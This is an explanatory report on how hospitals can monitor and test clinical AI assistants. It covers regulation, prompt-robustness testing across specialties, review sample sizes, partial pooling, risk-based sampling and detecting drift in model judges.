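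Kellogg and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this monitoring, but they warn that the computing, specialist staff and human labelling may be too expensive for some institutions. They hope that hospitals using the same models will share results through a "monitoring commons". They think this could work without sharing patient data, as long as the hospitals log their use of models in the same way.

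### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still working out how it wants companies to monitor AI devices in use. On September 30, 2025, it asked for public comments on monitoring these devices, including those that use generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*. Some companies replied that existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the device maker Olympus favoured using manufacturers' existing quality systems.

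The FDA followed with a discussion paper on generative AI on August 18, 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that existing rules may not fit because they require manufacturers to verify a released device again after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift without one. The FDA's suggestions include periodic benchmark tests, clinician review of sampled outputs and monitoring for declining performance. These suggestions resemble Kellogg and colleagues' two tiers. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has been reluctant to do this in the past and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

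These suggestions are not binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting advice on generative AI and finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

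On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that the work involved developing a method with US hospitals, but gave no timetable. ECRI has also begun collecting reports of errors involving AI.

The FDA's plans concern medical devices, and it is less clear what should apply to tools that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices.

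The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems after they go on the market. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. Kellogg and colleagues argue that monitoring by capability fits the Act's requirements, which include tracking data, assessing performance and dealing with new risks. But the Act concerns the performance of particular systems, so results pooled across several tasks would not be enough unless the hospital or manufacturer could also separate them by system.

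### Evidence from live use

There is little evidence on how well any form of monitoring works in hospitals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases and found 18 studies of how clinical AI performs after development and how hospitals oversee it. Most came from high-income countries, and many were about radiology. Only some examined monitoring in live use, and none was a prospective trial of an intervention. All the studies of language models tested them before deployment.

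The review did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or companies' reports, so hospitals may be doing more than it found. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) searched more widely and also found little. Of its 78 studies, nine involved real clinical use and nine described monitoring after deployment, though describing a monitoring plan doesn't show that it catches faults.

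The studies covered by El Arab and colleagues also suggest that overall performance is a poor warning sign, because clinically important changes in the data sometimes occurred without an obvious fall in average results. A useful model can even appear to get worse. If its alert leads doctors to prevent a patient's collapse, the records will contain an alert with no collapse after it, which looks like a false alarm.

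A hospital could test Kellogg and colleagues' proposal without waiting for a real fault. Engineers could introduce faults, such as cutting off long inputs or restoring an outdated leaflet, into a copy of the system that no patient uses, then rerun logged requests on it. They could then compare how quickly monitoring by task, by capability and by shared component detected each fault, and how many false alarms each method raised in runs without faults.

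## How to test prompt robustness and consistency across specialties

To test how wording affects its assistant's advice, a hospital needs a set of cases with agreed answers. Staff then run each case in several wordings before launch and after every change. Staff can also use these cases to check whether the assistant works as well in dermatology as in cardiology, although that comparison requires far more cases than most published studies have used.

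### Recording the system and choosing cases

A tester first records everything that could affect an answer. For the hospital's assistant, that includes the model version, system prompt, template, reasoning effort, retrieval settings, the version of every leaflet in the index and the software that trims or filters text. A product name is not precise enough to identify the model. Harada listed each model's digest (a code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file does), degree of compression, serving software and graphics card. A hospital that rents its model can't obtain a digest, but it can record the provider's exact version name and the date, and store each input as the model received it.

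The cases should come from real requests. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care physicians had asked specialists about their patients. Three physicians sampled these at random and found 149 with enough detail to judge. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, all approved by specialists. To protect privacy, physicians altered details that didn't matter, such as exact ages.

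Such requests contain gaps and distractions that exam questions lack, though choosing detailed cases and adding clarifications removed some of them. A hospital testing a public chatbot should keep the vague messages, because visitors will send them. A random sample will contain few emergencies, so the hospital can add more, but it should report them separately so that the average still describes ordinary use. It also needs some cases in which changing a fact should change the advice.

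### Writing and checking variants

For each case, Wu and colleagues gave specialists 20 changes that a language model had proposed, such as an extra item of medical history. The specialists picked ten that should not affect the recommendations. All the models did worse on the resulting variants, though clinical tools that search medical sources declined less than general models.

Software can't reliably make this choice alone. Many programs compare texts by their embeddings, and Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may seem similar by that measure. Their programs tested for implication instead and passed 1,776 variants. The clinician rejected only 15, so such screening can save clinicians a lot of time.

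Exam questions have one agreed answer, but a message about a swollen calf requires a judgment of urgency. Several clinicians should therefore rate the urgency of each wording independently, without seeing the model's advice or more than one version of the same case. Another panel, which *Sense and Sensitivity* lacked, should rate the original wording again to measure how much clinicians disagree when the wording is the same.

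Testers should report results for each kind of prompt variant separately. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered the accuracy of open models by 1.8 points on average and did not affect GPT-4.1-Nano. Adding false information lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. Averaging the results for both kinds of variant would hide this difference, and only the everyday wording leaves the question's content unchanged.

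### Which realistic tests are missing

A prompt variant can preserve the medical meaning and still be something nobody would write. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 robustness studies from a September 2025 search. They asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly put each question to a model during routine work. Eleven studies used only tests that met this standard, and three used both plausible and implausible tests.

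Of the other 19 studies, 15 relied on deception, for example by hiding instructions in a medical image. Three used input that doesn't occur in clinical work, such as text with the key medical terms blanked out. The last, MedPerturb, is in this group because it swapped patients' genders. Having experts on the team did not guarantee realistic tests, and only eight of the 19 studies whose teams had matching clinical expertise used plausible tests throughout.

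Some of these classifications are debatable. Each version of a message in MedPerturb could be real on its own, even though no patient changes gender between two messages, and comparing matched pairs is a good way to look for bias. Chang and colleagues also classed a study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT as deceptive, although small talk is common in clinics. Their standard concerns clinicians' questions, so it doesn't directly cover what the hospital's visitors write. Tests that try to deceive a model still matter for security, but they don't show how often ordinary use goes wrong.

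The studies provide little evidence on how models handle incomplete records, ambiguous questions or questions beyond their competence. Nearly all of them tested isolated prompts, whereas a diagnosis develops as new information arrives. The hospital could test some of this by leaving the father's surgery out of the opening message and adding it two turns later, or by supplying a record that lists his medicines as "not documented". In some of these cases the best reply is a question, so graders must be able to mark a question as correct.

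### Running the test and grading the answers

The tester runs each original wording many times to measure sampling variation, and runs the variants equally often. Originals and variants should run in random order. If all the originals run on Monday and all the variants on Tuesday, an overnight change to the provider's servers will look like an effect of wording.

Graders should count unusable answers instead of dropping them. Harada measured how far the probabilities of diagnoses and actions shifted between prompts, using only pairs in which both answers were valid. With instructions meant to make gpt-oss 20B more consistent, its average shift fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.234, but the share of invalid answers at the last stage of a case rose from 26.7% to 39.9%. A hospital that looked only at the shift would have chosen the prompt that produced more invalid answers.

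Accuracy and harm also need separate grades. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* points out that a reply can explain an illness correctly and still give unsafe advice about when to seek care. Wu and colleagues had three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rate each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 or omitting one rated 9 counted as a severe error. If the physicians did not all consider the harm severe, the researchers lowered the error's severity by one level.

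By this method, the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a grader who only looks for false statements would miss most of them. However, the method is strict because it often counts an action as omitted if the reply only implies it, and it assumes that someone follows the advice without adding anything.

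### What each measure shows

No single score is enough, because a change in wording can affect the average, individual patients or only the seriousness of the errors.

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the advice right? | Mean accuracy over all wordings | Gains and losses that cancel |
| How badly can one wording do? | Accuracy with the worst variant | How common such a wording is |
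| How often does rewording change a patient's advice? | Rate of changed answers, compared with repeats of the original | Whether the change did harm |
| Do all the wordings lead to the same advice? | Agreement between variants | Consistent mistakes |
| How much damage could errors do? | Clinicians' severity ratings | Rare severe errors, if the sample is small |

INS and WTD are more detailed versions of the third measure. Comparing two systems' worst variants is fair only if each system is tested on the same number of variants.

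High agreement can hide serious weaknesses. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, Llama-3.1-405B gave the same answer on all five attempts to 96.6% of questions, but it answered only 47.7% of the clinical examination questions correctly. A model's confidence can't replace these measures either. Alkaeed and colleagues found that changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in answers. Mistral-7B answered 38% of one set of exam questions correctly, but its average confidence was 91%.

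If reviewers find no severe errors in 300 independent answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would produce none about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05).

### Setting alarm limits and running the test again

The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results of a change. Suppose staff run 300 original messages twice and 4% of the answers differ. Later, they compare the originals with reworded versions of 300 cases. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An alarm set two standard errors above the baseline would go off at about 7.2%. This limit only separates an effect from noise. Clinicians still have to decide how much instability is acceptable, and a single severe error may justify an investigation.

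Staff should repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or index, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed, since a provider can alter its servers without notice. In a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu recommends trying each new prompt on a limited scale first, with conditions for restoring the old one, and monitoring the worst-performing group of cases as well as the average.

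The people who improve the prompt shouldn't see all of the test cases. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. When they gave one model the published answers and trained another on them, both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. Similarly, a hospital that keeps adjusting its prompt until the same 300 messages pass could get a good score that doesn't carry over to messages from new visitors.

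### Separating accuracy, stability and difficulty

A system is consistent across specialties if it is equally accurate and equally stable in all of them. A lower score in one specialty may only mean that its cases are harder. Harder cases can also make a system look less stable, because sampling variation is usually larger on them. The invented results below show how to distinguish difficulty from instability.

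| Specialty | Model's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy, same cases | Answers changed, same wording | Answers changed, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 92% | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Dermatology | 91% | 92% | 3% | 12% |
| Neurology | 75% | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Paediatrics | 80% | 94% | 7% | 8% |

Rewording the prompt changes 12% of the answers in both dermatology and neurology, but wording is a problem only in dermatology. The neurology answers vary almost as much when the wording stays the same, and physicians find those cases hard too. In paediatrics, the model's answers are stable but much less accurate than physicians' answers on the same cases, which suggests that the model is weak in that specialty.

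*Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* shows why the physicians' column matters. It compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had answered the same 1,426 questions on Medscape, a website for health professionals.

| Field | Questions | Medscape respondents | o1 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 766 | 83.3% | 93.6% | +10.3 |
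| Minor specialties | 390 | 85.4% | 95.4% | +10.0 |
| Paediatrics | 108 | 92.6% | 91.7% | −0.9 |
| Major surgery | 87 | 87.4% | 96.6% | +9.2 |
| Psychiatry | 75 | 86.7% | 97.3% | +10.6 |

o1's own scores differ by less than six points, and paediatrics is only slightly below internal medicine. But the respondents found internal medicine hardest and paediatrics easiest, and paediatrics is the only field in which o1 had no advantage. Part of the reason is that their score there left only 7.4 points to gain. With 108 questions, and after picking out the most unusual of five fields, the result is a good reason to test o1 further on paediatrics but no proof of a weakness.

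### What studies by specialty have found

Many reported differences between specialties are based on only a few cases. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* had between 8 questions (immunology) and 27 (cardiology) per specialty, so one immunology answer changed the score by 12.5 percentage points. In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, Claude 4 Opus scored 100% in cardiology (11 of 11 cases) and 80% in pulmonology (8 of 10). If the two errors had fallen at random among these 21 cases, there would have been a 21% chance that both were in pulmonology.

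Larger gaps between specialties are harder to dismiss. In *AgentClinic*'s simulated consultations, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 68.5% of gynaecology cases but only 32.3% of emergency cases. The older GPT-3.5 scored 41.9% in emergency medicine. Both emergency scores are consistent with a set of 31 cases, which would make GPT-3.5's lead three patients. These models are all old now, and the gap between specialties may reflect differences in the cases as much as in GPT-4's ability.

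The seriousness of errors may also vary by specialty. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), physicians rated the potential harm of answers to crowdsourced cases. The median rating was 1.0 in most specialties, 2.0 in internal medicine and 3.0 in neurology. A specialty needed only ten entries to be included.

Specialty labels can be uncertain. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 69% of haematology questions and 58% of surgery questions correctly, but another language model had sorted the questions into specialties, and people checked only samples of the sorting. Sorting errors would usually make real differences between specialties look smaller.

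There is even less evidence on whether models answer less consistently in some specialties than in others. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports accuracy for 12 areas of oral and facial surgery. It measured consistency by asking each model 170 of the questions again, and 86.5% to 95.9% of the answers stayed the same. That is about 14 repeated questions per area, too few to tell which areas are less consistent. The gastroenterology study likewise reports consistency only for all its questions combined.

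*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* compared each scenario with altered versions of itself, so differences in difficulty between scenarios didn't affect the comparison. But its 30 scenarios cover 21 medical domains, so most domains have only one or two. Chang and colleagues also concluded that robustness studies varied too much to compare subspecialties systematically.

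### How many answers people must review

Suppose the hospital wants to tell a specialty with a 5% error rate from one with 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two are equal, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of answers from each specialty is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

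where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and 0.84 from the power. With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.05 and p<sub>2</sub> = 0.10, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432. Twelve specialties would need 5,184 reviewed answers. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 432 hours. With only 100 answers per specialty, the hospital would detect the difference about 27% of the time.

The 5,184 answers are enough for only one planned comparison. Comparing all 66 pairs of the twelve specialties means dividing the 5% false-alarm limit among them, which raises the requirement to about 975 answers per specialty, or 11,700 in all. If the hospital only wants to know whether each specialty's rate exceeds a fixed limit of 5%, it needs only about 185 answers per specialty to detect a true rate of 10%, or 308 after correcting for twelve comparisons.

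All these figures assume independent answers, which rewording the same cases does not provide. In Wu and colleagues' results, the correlation between outcomes for versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85. With m versions per case and a correlation of ρ, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each of their cases has 11 versions, so the factor is between 6 and 9.5. The 110 answers per specialty therefore give about as much information on average performance as 12 to 18 independent ones. If the same correlation applied to the hospital's errors, matching 432 independent answers would take 236 to 373 cases with 11 versions each. More variants help measure stability, but comparing accuracy between specialties mostly requires more patients.

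Current reviews are much smaller. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians from several specialties checked 356 of the 7,545 notes that AI drafted over two months. Those 356 notes are fewer than the calculation requires for a single specialty.

### Partial pooling and risk-based sampling

Partial pooling reduces the burden by letting specialties with little data borrow information from the others. Unlike adding up flags across tasks, it keeps a separate estimate for each specialty but moves it towards the overall average. In a simple version,

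estimate = w × specialty's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ<sup>2</sup> / (τ<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>).

Here τ is the typical true difference between specialties, and σ is the standard error of the specialty's own rate. Suppose the overall error rate is 5%, τ is two percentage points, and reviewers find 6 errors in 50 dermatology answers, or 12%. Calculating σ from the overall rate gives a w of about 0.30 and an estimate of 7.1%. With 48 errors in 400 answers, the observed rate is still 12%, but w rises to 0.77 and the estimate to 10.4%.

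*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applied partial pooling to nine groups of evaluation results. When analysed separately, three groups were inconclusive. After pooling, all nine indicated no meaningful effect, though one did so only with a much wider tolerance.

Pooling assumes that the specialties are similar enough for results in one to help estimate results in another. If dermatology uses a separate, outdated set of leaflets, that assumption fails and pooling would make a real fault look milder, especially with few dermatology cases. The hospital should always examine each specialty's unpooled rate too, and should not pool specialties that use different prompts or indexes.

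In risk-based sampling, people review a larger share of the answers that are likely to be wrong or dangerous. Suppose 500 of 10,000 monthly answers concern possible emergencies. Reviewers read 200 of these and find 30 errors (15%), then read 200 of the other 9,500 and find 6 (3%). The raw error rate in the combined sample is 9%, which greatly overstates the overall rate. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimate of (0.15 × 500 + 0.03 × 9,500) / 10,000, or 3.6%.

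Risk-based sampling works only if the hospital can identify risky answers in advance. The sorting software may classify an answer that misses an emergency as routine, so reviewers also need to check some randomly chosen answers from every group. The method is better for finding severe errors than for comparing specialties, because few answers will be reviewed from a specialty with few apparent emergencies.

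### When the judge changes

A model judge could grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores can change when the grading prompt changes. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* gives an extreme example, in which ChatGPT graded the same eight stored answers from Gemini with three versions of a grading prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight answers as lacking the required structure under the first version, and none under the later two.

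Eight answers are too few to show how common such large shifts are, but they cast doubt on the paper's other main result. When Zhu made the required format less explicit, the number of answers with a broken structure rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48. If the first grading version produced these counts, as seems likely, the eight disputed answers make up almost a quarter of the 34. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version constant and never combining scores from different versions. When a hospital has to change its judge, it can regrade the stored answers with the new one.

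A provider may also change the judge without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) detects this by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of reference cases that people have already graded. The cases and human grades stay the same even if the assistant gets worse, so a change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from the judge or from chance.

Each repeated check of the gap adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after each new observation, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each new grade. Larger factors indicate a shift. If the judge is unchanged, the factor averages 1, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. Li uses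 a higher threshold to allow for several grading criteria and for shifts in both directions.

This method detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. After Li gave the judge a stricter grading prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. Neither dataset was medical. If the judge and the assistant both appear to change at about the same time, the rule attributes the change to the judge, so a hospital should recheck the assistant after fixing the judge. When Li simulated a decline limited to one topic, monitoring each topic separately detected it but monitoring all topics together never did, which is a reason to monitor specialties separately.

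Fixed reference cases can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a judge's loss of agreement with people, which can happen even to an unchanged judge when the cases change. If the hospital opened a paediatric service, a judge tested only on adults might grade the new answers badly while still scoring the same on the old reference cases. Only human grades on recent answers would expose this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service where people review about 300 outputs a week, with extra weight on new items. These reviewers found faults in particular genres that the overall agreement score did not show.

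A judge's reliability also depends on what it has to grade. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which different judges' absolute scores hardly agreed (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues' judge decided whether a reply contained each action on a list. Its agreement with physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians, and replacing the model that made the final check hardly changed the result. The 0.042 and 0.804 are different statistics, but the gap suggests that hospitals should ask a judge to check for specific actions instead of giving an overall mark.

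Even a stable judge makes errors, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Suppose a judge marks 8% of all dermatology answers as wrong. In a random sample of those answers that people also grade, the judge marks 9% wrong and the people mark 6% wrong. Subtracting this three-point difference from the 8% gives a corrected rate of 5%, with a margin of error that comes from the human-graded sample. The hospital has to make this correction separately for each specialty, because a judge that is too strict only in dermatology would otherwise make the assistant look worse there.
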